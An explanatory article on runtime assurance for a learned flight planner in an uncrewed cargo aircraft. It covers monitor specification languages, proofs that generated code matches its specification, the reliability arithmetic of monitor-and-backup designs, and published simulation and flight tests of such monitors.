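Developers can avoid many programming mistakes by writing only the low-level requirements and letting a tool generate the code. Several such tools use a stream language, which represents each quantity as a sequence of values over time. One stream might hold the aircraft's measured position and another its distance from the boundary. A trigger fires when that distance falls below the takeover distance.

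In *Certification Aspects of Runtime Assurance for Urban Air Mobility*, Torens, Nagarajan and colleagues use RTLola, a stream language that generates Rust code. RTLola first checks the streams for circular dependencies and calculates how much memory the monitor will need. They compare the approach with 16 objectives of DO-178C and, for several of these, argue that automatic compilation ensures that the code complies with the specification.

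Their printed example gives reason to check both the specification and the code. The monitor is supposed to raise an alarm if the error in another aircraft's bearing exceeds 0.8° at a range of more than 14 nautical miles. As printed, the specification counts the requirement as met when the error is above 0.8 and raises the alarm otherwise, which is backwards. The printed Rust code also computes a different formula from the specification. At a range of 20 km, the specification gives an error of 0.019 radians, whereas the code gives −1.55. These may only be slips in preparing the paper, but checks for circular definitions and memory use would catch neither of them.

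R2U2 is another monitoring tool. It checks formulas in temporal logic, a notation for conditions about order and timing, so it would suit rules such as "the planner's last path must never be more than 1.1 seconds old". *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu) applies R2U2 to a neural network that steers a taxiing aircraft along the centre of a runway. If the network misbehaves, R2U2 can switch to a simpler method, or stop the aircraft and call a remote operator.

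One of their formulas is meant to raise an alarm when a heading error of more than 10° lasts longer than about ten seconds. Taken literally, it would also raise the alarm immediately at a steady 9°, because it requires the error at every moment to be either at most 8° or above 10°. Formal notation removes ambiguity, but engineers can still use it to write the wrong condition, so they have to check the specification separately, for example by simulating it or proving that it implies the takeover rule.

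#### Proving that the code matches

NASA uses a stream language called Copilot to write monitors for experimental drones and rovers. Copilot generates C code, and for years its users had to trust that the code was right. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) describes CopilotVerifier, which produces a proof for each monitor it checks.

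The proof is an induction, like the proof of the takeover rule:

1. The tool shows that the specification and the C program start with the same stored values.
2. It assumes that their stored values match at some arbitrary moment, and lets both advance by one step with the same input.
3. It shows that the stored values still match and that both fire the same triggers with the same data.

The two therefore behave identically at every step, however long the flight lasts. The tool also checks that the C program can't read or write outside its arrays. For a simple thermostat, the second and third steps produce 44 small statements, which an automatic solver proves.

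Scott and colleagues ran the tool on Copilot's own test examples and found at least eight bugs in Copilot. In one, the C code gave the sign of zero as 1, while the specification gave it as 0. Such a mistake might matter in a monitor that compares an aircraft's closing speed with zero. The tool took just under a year to build. It has since checked a monitor that detects when a drone comes too close to another aircraft, proving the main statement in less than a second. It has also checked monitors that NASA flew on drones to warn of dangerous flight mode changes.

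The proof has gaps that matter for the cargo aircraft. By default, the tool shows that the C program performs the same decimal arithmetic in the same order as the specification, but not that rounding errors are small. The proof also depends on the compiler translating the C into machine code correctly. The tool analyses a version compiled with little optimisation, so the developers have to justify any stronger optimisation in the version that flies.

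The generated code has no loops, which makes the proof easier but limits what the monitor can do. One formula gives the takeover distance for a straight boundary, but simulating a 20-second escape in steps of 0.1 s would require writing out all 200 steps, and the resulting statements might be too large for the solver. A simpler monitor that takes over earlier may therefore be better, even though it leaves the planner less room to fly, because the developers can prove more about it.

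Developers could instead qualify the code generator under DO-330, the standard for software tools. Torens and colleagues note that a generator falls into the strictest category because it could insert an error into the flight software. For level A software, that category requires the most demanding of five qualification levels. A tool that only checks finished code is easier to qualify because it can miss an error but can't add one.

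### Proving the kernel and the machine code

The monitor also relies on the kernel, and a kernel fault could defeat even a perfect monitor. seL4 is a small kernel that keeps programs apart, as an ARINC 653 kernel does, though it isn't an ARINC 653 operating system. Its developers proved that its C code meets its specification. The work took 20 person-years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). Few avionics suppliers could justify that effort, especially if they had to repeat part of it after every change.

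The same report suggests that the effort needed for formal verification is falling quickly. Anthropic and the verification company Theorem had the AI model Claude write proofs about 123 open-source libraries. They started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program many random inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude turned each test into a statement about all inputs and proved it for the compiled program.

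The proofs cover 239 entry points and inputs below 64 MB, in a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). A program of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 lines per instruction, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). A separate program called a proof checker verifies each step, so reviewers need to read only the statement that Claude proved and the model of the computer.

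At the same rate, a monitor compiled to 3,000 instructions might need 100,000 lines of proof. Since the proofs apply to machine code, the developers would no longer have to trust the compiler. But most of the proofs show only that a program doesn't crash, and a monitor that approved every path would pass that test. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a data compression program, follows its published specification. The monitor's developers would need a proof of that kind, with the takeover rule as the specification.

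Neither kind of proof covers delays from shared hardware. The developers still have to show that the monitor finishes within its 5 ms window.

### How often the monitor may fail

Suppose the planner proposes a path that would cause a crash once in 100 flight hours. Call each such path a demand on the monitor. If the crash rate must stay below 10⁻⁹ per hour, the monitor may miss at most one demand in ten million:

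10⁻² demands per hour × 10⁻⁷ misses per demand = 10⁻⁹ crashes per hour

The allowance depends entirely on the planner:

| Dangerous paths from the planner | Share the monitor may miss |
|---|---|
| One in 10,000 hours | 10⁻⁵ |
| One in 100 hours | 10⁻⁷ |
| One per hour | 10⁻⁹ |
| Every path, or 3,600 per hour | 2.8 × 10⁻¹³ |

The last row requires no assumptions about the planner. Unlike the proof of the takeover rule, this estimate depends on the planner's quality, because a worse planner gives any remaining fault in the monitor more chances to cause a failure.

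The allowance also applies to the paths this planner gets wrong. If the planner errs mainly in narrow valleys, and the monitor has a bug that appears only there, the monitor could miss most demands even though it catches almost every bad path in tests over open country. Repeating the check every 50 ms wouldn't help much, because the monitor would probably make the same mistake each time.

### Why testing can't settle it

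If the true crash rate is λ per hour, the chance of flying T hours without a crash is e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that the rate is below λ, testers need this chance to be no more than 5%, which gives:

T = ln 20 ÷ λ ≈ 3 ÷ λ

Demonstrating a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour in flight would take 3 × 10⁹ hours without a crash, or about 340,000 years. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying day and night would need 340 years, and any change to the monitor would restart the count.

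Butler and Finelli made this argument at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, then examined the usual ways around it. One is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 with one bug removed to less than 0.001 with six removed. If the trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight, and finding the last bug would take an average of 340,000 years.

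Another approach is to write several versions of a program and take a majority vote of their outputs. If three versions each fail once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, at least two fail together in about three runs in a trillion. At 3,600 runs per hour, the rate of such failures is about 10⁻⁸ per hour. Without independence, it could be anywhere from zero to about 10⁻² per hour. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli cite, 27 versions of a program failed together far more often than independence would predict, because programmers tend to find the same problems difficult.

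Developers could also test the monitor only on demands, meaning dangerous paths. Showing that it misses fewer than one in 10⁷ would take 3 × 10⁷ dangerous paths without a miss. If each took 20 seconds to simulate, 1,000 computers could finish in a week. But the result would apply to the aircraft only if the simulator produced each kind of dangerous path as often as the real planner does, and if an independent check could correctly judge each of the monitor's answers. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, consider strong evidence from such testing feasible down to a failure probability of about 10⁻⁴ per demand, which is a thousand times too high for this planner.

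### A monitor that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby propose asking how likely the simple part of a system is to be imperfect, rather than how often it fails. A part is imperfect if it contains at least one fault that could cause a critical failure.

The idea came from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The main one has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody thought a claim that it was free of faults was plausible. The other is hard-wired and much simpler, so the same claim might be believable. The planner and the monitor differ in much the same way.

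Let f be the rate at which the planner proposes dangerous paths and q the probability that the monitor is imperfect. The argument has three steps:

1. If the monitor is perfect, it rejects every dangerous path, and none of them causes a crash.
2. If it is imperfect, assume the worst, which is that it misses all of them.
3. Whether the monitor contains a fault is already settled before the flight. It therefore doesn't depend on whether the planner makes a mistake today, and the two numbers can be multiplied.

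The crash rate from missed paths is therefore at most f × q.

The third step avoids the problem that undermines voting between versions. The failure probabilities of two versions can't simply be multiplied, because the same difficult valley may make both fail. Whether the monitor is perfect, however, doesn't depend on which valley the aircraft is flying through. This argument works only if "perfect" means that the monitor never fails on any demand. A valid proof is not enough, because the specification behind it could be wrong.

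#### Applying the bound

Littlewood and Rushby consider values of q between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible for a simple, thoroughly analysed program. Even if q is 10⁻⁴, the cargo aircraft with one dangerous path in 100 hours could have up to 10⁻² × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁶ crashes per hour, a thousand times the target.

The developers could close this gap with a better planner. If it proposed a dangerous path only once in 100,000 hours, the bound would be 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁹. By the earlier formula, showing that rate would take 300,000 hours without a dangerous path, which 100 simulators running in real time could complete in about four months.

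The developers could also try to show that even an imperfect monitor would miss few dangerous paths. If it missed at most one in 1,000, the original planner would be good enough, because 10⁻² × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ is also 10⁻⁹. The monitor would have to catch about 3,000 dangerous paths without a miss, which at one path per 100 hours would again take 300,000 hours. This argument goes beyond the bound and brings back the dependence on difficult valleys, so the paths would have to come from the planner that will fly, and the developers would need a new set if they retrained it.

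In both cases, the claim about perfection reduces the testing needed from 3 × 10⁹ hours to 3 × 10⁵. Littlewood and Rushby see their result as a possible mathematical basis for the rule that lets a level C function and a level A monitor together meet a level A requirement.

An authority might also accept a higher crash rate for an aircraft with nobody on board. If the limit were 10⁻⁶ per hour, the original planner would just meet it with a q of 10⁻⁴.

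### What remains to be judged

The bound avoids an impossible measurement, but somebody has to estimate the probability that the monitor contains a dangerous fault. A probability of 10⁻⁴ means that about one in 10,000 monitors developed in this way would contain such a fault, and nobody has developed 10,000 comparable monitors. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* proposes using the operating record of earlier, similar systems. But engineers would need about 30,000 similar programs, all known to be free of faults, to support 10⁻⁴ at 95% confidence by simple counting.

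Proofs are probably better evidence. An assessor can ask how much of the monitor they cover, whether they extend to the machine code, and how far to trust the model of the processor. The flight control software on Qantas Flight 72 is a reason for caution, because it was imperfect by this definition from the start despite its rigorous development and long record. Littlewood and Rushby also hold that if the final assessment finds a fault, the claim of perfection is lost and the developers have to replace the whole program instead of patching it.

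#### Shared causes

The multiplication leaves out anything that can mislead the planner and the monitor together, such as a wrong map. Littlewood and Rushby add a separate term, M, for these failures:

crash rate ≤ M + f × q

If a position error misled both programs and caused a crash once in a million hours, M alone would be 10⁻⁶, and no improvement to the monitor's code could reduce it. British assessors of nuclear systems commonly reject claims that the probability of common-cause failure is below 10⁻⁵ per demand. Littlewood and Rushby argue that designers can make M much smaller in an aircraft, because M covers only identifiable parts such as sensors. The developers would have to show this for every data source the planner and monitor share.

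Assessors also have to estimate f and q, and one piece of evidence can affect both estimates. An assessor who sees the planner fly into a simulated hill may doubt that the developers understood the terrain requirements, and so trust the monitor less. Littlewood and Rushby hoped to cover such doubts with an additional allowance or to avoid them by making the two parts very different. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later accepted, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, that an assessor's beliefs about the two parts will not be independent.

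Littlewood and Rushby cite a method that multiplies the claimed bounds and adds the doubts, without requiring the assessor's beliefs about f and q to be independent. If an assessor is 95% confident that f is below 10⁻⁵ and 95% confident that q is below 10⁻⁴, the assessor can be at least 90% confident that their product is below 10⁻⁹. The method doesn't bound the rate in the other 10% of cases, which is a problem for a regulator who wants a single average figure.

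#### Perfect at what?

The monitor also has to check the right property. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe on a flight from Hong Kong to London, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer that controlled fuel transfer was generating correct commands but could not send them. Another computer measured the fuel independently, but the warning system was designed to suppress its low-fuel alarm unless both fuel-control computers had failed.

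Littlewood and Rushby conclude that monitors should check properties from the safety case, the overall argument that the aircraft is safe, rather than the detailed requirements of one component. In the A340, a monitor could have checked whether fuel was properly distributed among the tanks and raised the alarm much earlier. For the cargo aircraft, a property of this kind is that an escape turn is still available, not that the planner's message has the right format.

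### Counting unneeded takeovers

A monitor can also cause harm by taking over when nothing is wrong. Suppose this happens once in 1,000 hours, and each unneeded takeover has a 1 in 100,000 chance of ending in disaster, perhaps because the turn takes the aircraft towards traffic that the monitor can't see. The resulting crash rate is:

10⁻³ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁸ per hour

The failure rate from unneeded takeovers is ten times the target, even if the monitor never misses a dangerous path. To meet the target, the developers would have to cut either the frequency of these takeovers or the risk of each one by a factor of ten.

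Better software might not prevent failures caused by a flawed specification. In May 1997, the pilots of an American Airlines Airbus A300 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main instrument displays went blank. A monitor had treated roll rates above 40° per second as physically implausible, classified the data as faulty and triggered an automatic reset. The roll rates were real, but the monitor had worked as specified. Similarly, the cargo aircraft's monitor may take over on a calm day because its rule assumes a 15 m/s wind, and proving that the code follows the rule wouldn't prevent that.

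Needed takeovers carry a risk as well. If the planner proposes a dangerous path once in 100 hours and each rescue has the same 1 in 100,000 chance of disaster, the rescues alone cause 10⁻⁷ crashes per hour. The following table adds up the three sources, with a q of 10⁻⁴ and no allowance for shared causes:

| | Original planner | Better planner | Better planner and fewer unneeded takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
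| Dangerous paths per hour | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Unneeded takeovers per hour | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Crashes per hour from missed paths, at most | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ |
| Crashes per hour in needed takeovers | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Crashes per hour in unneeded takeovers | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| **Total** | **1.1 × 10⁻⁶** | **1.1 × 10⁻⁸** | **1.2 × 10⁻⁹** |

With the original planner, missed paths make up most of the total. Once the planner is a thousand times better, unneeded takeovers account for about nine-tenths of the remaining risk. At that point, a larger safety margin could make the aircraft less safe by causing more unneeded takeovers. Even the last column is slightly above 10⁻⁹, so the developers would still need a safer escape manoeuvre, a better planner or stronger evidence that the monitor is perfect.

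## What simulations and flight tests have shown

The crash rates calculated for the cargo aircraft depend on assumed numbers, such as one dangerous path per 100 flight hours. The published experiments are far too small to measure these numbers. They are more useful for finding out whether isolation, a monitor and a backup work together on real machines, and what goes wrong when engineers try to build them.

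### A pendulum and a rover

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment that comes closest to putting the whole arrangement on one computer, though it did not involve an aircraft. A neural network and its monitor ran on the same multicore chip, which a hypervisor divided into two virtual machines with separate processor cores and memory. One machine ran the network under Linux. The other ran the monitor and the backup controller, and only it could command the motors. The hypervisor could also partition the cache and reserve memory bandwidth to reduce interference. Its protected memory and fixed message channels serve much the same purpose as those of an ARINC 653 system, although it was not one.

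The first test used a pole on the end of a rotating arm, which falls over unless a motor keeps moving the arm. The untrusted controller was a network with only 769 parameters. Every 2 ms, the monitor combined the angles and speeds of the pole and the arm into an index, which is 0 when the pole is balanced and 1 at the edge of the region from which the backup can certainly recover it. The backup took over when the index reached 1 and kept control until it fell to 0.1. When a hard push made the network start to lose control of the pole, the backup brought it upright again.

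This monitor checked where the pole was but skipped the step of the takeover rule that predicts where it will be at the next check. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that guaranteeing stability requires this prediction. They omitted it because the computer had little time to spare, their estimate of the recoverable region was cautious, and the omission never caused a problem in their experiments. An authority would be unlikely to accept that reasoning for a level A monitor.

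The timing was also tight. In 10,000 measurements, sending the pole's state to the network and getting a command back took between 0.29 and 3.98 ms, and the limit was 4 ms. A late command would not necessarily have mattered, because the monitor also switched to the backup if no fresh message arrived.

The second test used a wheeled rover that had to drive about 20 m along a corridor. A network trained by reinforcement learning chose its speed and direction. The monitor measured distances with lidar and defined three zones around the rover. An obstacle in either of the outer two zones limited the speed to 1.5 or 1 m/s, and an obstacle in the innermost zone stopped the rover until a person approved a restart.

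| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Driving at a wall at close to the top speed of 3 m/s | The rover stopped in time |
| Someone throws a cardboard box in front of the rover | The monitor ordered a stop within 100 ms |
| An outsider doubles the network's speed commands | The rover reached the end, and the monitor slowed it several times |

Nesti and colleagues illustrate each test with a single run and give no failure rate. The third test also exposes a weakness in the design. They had kept the side zones small because larger ones would have caused many unnecessary stops in a corridor only 2 m wide. They considered this safe partly because the network could never command more than 1 m/s. Doubling its commands made that assumption false. The rover didn't hit a wall, but the safety argument relied on a property of the untrusted controller, and a monitor is supposed to make such reliance unnecessary.

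Nesti and colleagues present this test as a simulated cyber-attack, though they concede it may not be a proper one. The test changed a multiplier that the network's own software was built to accept. They don't report trying to overwrite the monitor's memory or flood the memory bus, so the experiment is little evidence of how well the hypervisor isolates a program that does either. The rover's monitor also ran under Linux with ROS 2, a widely used set of robotics software that they say sometimes behaved unexpectedly. Both Linux and ROS 2 would be very hard to justify at level A.

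### Monitors on an ARINC 653 flight computer

An older experiment used an ARINC 653 operating system but had no learned component and no backup controller. *Runtime Monitoring on Hard Real-Time Operating Systems* (Darafsheh, 2015), a master's thesis, describes four flight computers running VxWorks 653. Each received the same data from the flight simulator X-Plane and ran the same conventional control laws for a fixed-wing aircraft. The monitors were written in Copilot, NASA's stream language. They raised an alarm if a value was out of range, such as a heading above 360° or an airspeed above 761 mph, or if the messages in one cycle did not belong together.

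The four computers differed in how they divided the work into partitions:

| Partitions | Contents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One | Flight control and monitor together | On time, but ran out of memory as Darafsheh added checks |
| Two | Flight control in one, monitor in the other | On time |
| Three | Sensing, control and actuation, each with its own monitor | Some commands always one period late |
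| Six | As above, with each monitor in a separate partition | Some commands always one period late |

The delays came from scheduling, not slow programs. The extra partitions pushed the last one so late in the timetable that its messages missed their slot on the network, which also ran to a fixed schedule. If the cargo aircraft's commands missed a slot that recurred every 100 ms, the aircraft would fly 6 m further before they took effect. An integrator therefore has to plan the partition and network schedules together.

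The monitors caught every faulty message that Darafsheh injected, but this was a weak test because the faults were values outside the ranges that the monitors checked. A range check would not detect that a planned path leads into a hillside.

Darafsheh found that the easiest way to add a monitor to an existing system was to put it in the same partition as the program it checks. This is unsafe with an untrusted planner, because a stray write from the planner could overwrite the monitor's memory. The two-partition layout is closest to what the cargo aircraft needs, and it was the only one without timing or memory problems. But Copilot could not yet read structured data, so the monitor first had to copy the values it needed into simple variables. Also, if the response to one alarm failed, all the checks in that monitor stopped.

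### From taxiing to a learned planner in flight

Collins Aerospace and Boeing worked on learned aircraft functions in Assured Autonomy, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a demonstration in which a network used camera images to estimate how far a taxiing aircraft was from the centre line. Three conventional monitors made their own estimates using GPS, edge detection in camera images and inertial sensors. A selector used whichever estimate it rated most reliable at the time.

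If the aircraft was too far off the line, or would be by the time it could stop, the system commanded it to slow down or stop. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to improve its estimate, so it avoids some unnecessary stops on the runway.

To produce unsafe behaviour, the Collins team ran a network at 4 p.m. that had been trained only on morning images, and another at noon that had been trained only on afternoon images. The monitors intervened in both cases. Cofer does not give the number of runs or say how the programs were isolated. He notes that the monitors and the backup might be no easier to verify than the network. In this case they probably were easier, but only because GPS could supply much the same information as the network. No similarly simple source can give a flight planner's monitor a good route.

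The programme then moved on to collision avoidance, this time with a learned function that planned a path for an aircraft in flight. According to Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, the system worked as follows:

1. A second aircraft played the intruder and broadcast its position.
2. When the two came into conflict, a neural network and a conventional backup planner each proposed a way round.
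3. The monitor predicted the intruder's path and the path of the test aircraft under each plan.
4. A selector chose a plan according to whether the two aircraft would stay far enough apart.

The team tested several encounter geometries, a moving storm cell and a deliberately defective network. Of the public tests, this one is closest to the cargo aircraft's planner, because the monitor checked a complete path before the aircraft flew it. The monitor's guarantee depends on assumptions about how other traffic behaves, so if the intruder turned unexpectedly, the monitor could give the wrong result for both plans at once. Cofer again does not report the number of encounters or the method of isolation.

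The network also had an unintended defect. Cofer describes a mathematical analysis showing that the network always turned away from a dangerously close aircraft flying in the same direction, but not always from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction* (2023), which appears to describe the same planner, mentions a live demonstration in Washington State in 2021. It reports a "relatively high number of failures" and concludes that the planner needs a monitor. Because the planner was trained by reinforcement learning, it would also fall outside the first issue of the draft standard for learned components.

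### Why a taxiing network fails

*Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2024), a NASA study, looked more closely at the causes of such failures. It tested two centre-line tracking networks in X-Plane, on trips down the runway of about three minutes each. A network trained on images from 9 a.m. did well until early afternoon. After 2 p.m. the aircraft cast a shadow on the runway, and the network practically stopped working.

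Of the two networks, the one that performed better overall failed when simulated dirt on the camera lens covered certain parts of the image. The other was less sensitive to dirt.

He and Schumann turned these findings into rules for R2U2, the monitoring tool that NASA had already applied to taxiing. If dirt appears in one of the critical areas, R2U2 switches to the second network, and if neither network is suitable, it switches to a conventional fallback. Another rule allows tracking only between 9 a.m. and 2.30 p.m. That window includes half an hour after performance starts to fall, so the threshold would need review. The paper does not report how often the monitor rescued the aircraft.

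Rules of this kind predict when a network is likely to be wrong, instead of checking whether its output is dangerous. They can prevent unnecessary takeovers, but they work only for causes of error that the engineers have already found. For the cargo aircraft, they would be useful alongside the takeover rule but a poor replacement for it.

Much of the other work on certifying learned functions is also about perception. In *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel applied the level D verification objectives to a network that finds airport signs. They tested it on an ordinary PC, with a dataset of 500 simulator images and about 50 real ones.

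### Automatic rescues on a NASA drone

NASA has also let a monitor take control of a real aircraft, although the untrusted part was not learned. Ancel, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities*, treated the commercial autopilot of an eight-rotor drone as untrusted. The monitoring software ran on separate computers, so the isolation was physical. Its responses depended on the danger:

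| Danger | Response |
|---|---|
| Poor satellite navigation, or less than 200 seconds of battery left | Land immediately |
| Lost radio link to the pilot | Fly to an assigned landing place |
| Less than 50 feet (15 m) from an obstacle | Hover |
| A possible crash onto people | Land immediately or at the assigned place, depending on the estimated risk |

On 61 flights between August 2021 and July 2022, the system only recorded what it would have done. On another 54 flights, up to October 2023, it sent its commands to the autopilot. The buildings and crowds were virtual, so the team could fly towards them without endangering anyone. In one flight the system responded to four dangers: it hovered twice, headed towards the assigned landing place once and landed immediately once. After each response the pilot took over, flew past the danger and switched the system back on.

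The drone reacted as expected in almost all cases, but when it was above a dense virtual crowd, the system ordered it to land immediately. Although the software had followed its table correctly, landing over a crowd may not be the safest response. Ancel and colleagues say that the virtual hazards gave good verification results but did not fully validate the system.

The backup is a bigger limitation because the monitor could only select the autopilot's own modes, such as hovering or landing. A fault that stopped the autopilot from controlling the drone would have disabled the backup too. Ancel and colleagues note that a full design needs an independent, highly assured controller. The autopilot also had its own safety procedure. On another flight, a weak radio signal triggered this procedure, and the drone turned towards a landing place just as the team expected the monitor to react to a building.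 NASA has since been studying how to coordinate several such systems on one aircraft.

### Fighter jets

#### The ground-collision system in service

The F-16's Auto GCAS has the strongest evidence of any system here because it protects pilots in ordinary service. In 2016, it saved an unconscious student in an unplanned dive. Ground collisions, the danger it guards against, were the leading cause of deaths in the F-16, according to *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*.

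Even so, a count of rescues can't give the system's failure rate. We would also need to know how many times it should have acted in a dive but didn't, and how many unneeded pull-ups it made per flight hour. Both figures would also reflect how human pilots fly. A pilot rarely heads for the ground, and usually for a different reason each time, whereas a learned planner might do so on every flight through the same valley.

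The rescue is also easier in an F-16, which can roll level and climb steeply within seconds, and the pilot can then take over again. The cargo aircraft turns slowly, has to stay within boundaries as well as avoid terrain, and may have to reach a landing site with no one on board.

#### The X-62A flights

The X-62A is a modified F-16 that AI software can fly. In September 2024 it carried the system that mixes a pilot's commands with those of a backup. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* reports 14 tests in five flights. A human pilot was the untrusted controller in all of them and deliberately tried to break the limits:

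- between 0.2 and 4 times the force of gravity
- between 18,700 and 22,700 feet
- a vertical boundary like the cargo aircraft's

The backup flew a level turn of up to 180°, much like the cargo aircraft's escape. It kept the aircraft inside the boundary and the altitude limits in every test, including a ten-minute test that combined all three kinds of limit. The acceleration exceeded its limit by fractions of a g because the aircraft's response was more complicated than the one in the model. The excess was harmless in this case, but a similar error in the model could be dangerous for an aircraft flying close to its stalling speed.

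Two other results matter for a planner that keeps pushing against a limit. When the pilot tried to fly through the altitude floor, the aircraft bobbed up and down near it because the team preferred to leave the pilot some control. Giving the backup more control could have damped this motion. The aircraft also lost speed rapidly in some tests.

The guarantee relied on a model that left out wind and did not predict changes in speed. Those omissions are serious for the cargo aircraft because its takeover distance depends heavily on both. In one test, the X-62A banked to 75°. A cargo aircraft could not do the same, because a level turn at that angle requires 3.9 times the normal lift.

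#### Autonomous flights in 2026

More recent flights have been longer, but they are weaker evidence about monitors. Aviation News' *Collins Aerospace Successfully Tests Sidekick Autonomy Software on YFQ-42A Jet* (2026) reports that Collins's software flew an uncrewed US Air Force jet for four hours in February 2026. A flight's length doesn't show whether a trained network chose the route or whether anything could have overruled it.

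Isolation also depends on how such software is installed. Collins Aerospace (2025), in slides about the seL4 kernel, describes mission software that can run in a Linux container and sends commands to the aircraft's autopilot over a network. Containers on one computer share a Linux kernel, so a container alone would not provide the isolation that the cargo aircraft's monitor needs. A separate autopilot computer would help, but only if it checks the commands.

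Civil tests have been more conservative. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Reliable Robotics completes FAA contract for detect-and-avoid data collection flights* (2026) describes flights that tested ACAS X around airports, with remote pilots and simulated traffic. ACAS X looks up its advice in precomputed tables, so these flights provide little evidence about a learned planner.

### What carries over to the cargo aircraft

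No public test appears to have combined ARINC 653 partitions, a monitor developed to level A or B, and a learned planner in flight. Each of the main experiments lacks at least one of these:

| Experiment | ARINC 653 partitions | Untrusted function | In flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum and rover | No, a hypervisor | Learned control | No |
| VxWorks 653 monitors | Yes | Conventional control | No |
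| Collins taxiing | Not reported | Learned perception | No |
| Boeing and Collins collision avoidance | Not reported | Learned planning | Yes |
| NASA centre-line tracking | Not reported | Learned perception | No |
| NASA drone | No, separate computers | Conventional autopilot | Yes |
| X-62A | Not reported | Human pilot | Yes |

None of these accounts gives a monitor's assurance level as A or B, though NASA calls the drone's geofence monitor highly assured.

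The switching carries over well to the cargo aircraft. On several quite different machines, a monitor that did not depend on the untrusted controller's inner workings took over and kept the machine within its limits. Darafsheh's timing results should also apply, because the aircraft would use the same kind of operating system.

The backups apply much less to an aeroplane in the air, which has to keep flying after the backup takes over until it can land. The rover and the taxiing aircraft could stop, and the simulated cars in the Synergistic Simplex study could brake. The drone could hover, as could the drones that stood in for spacecraft in *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024). The X-62A did have to keep flying, but it tested only the first part of that flight, with a pilot on board to take control afterwards.

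There were too few tests to establish a failure rate. Even if all 54 NASA flights with automatic responses had gone perfectly, the upper limit on the failure rate, at 95% confidence, would be about one flight in 18. The engineers also chose most of the faults, such as an out-of-range value or a network trained at the wrong time of day, so a monitor that handles those may still miss a fault that nobody thought to inject.

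Developers could fill much of the gap by combining existing methods. They could fly the real planner several thousand metres up, against virtual hills and boundaries, as NASA and the X-62A team did with their limits. On some flights they could replace it with a deliberately bad planner, and on others with the misbehaving program from the partitioning tests. They should also let the backup fly through to a landing, because none of the flights described here tested that.
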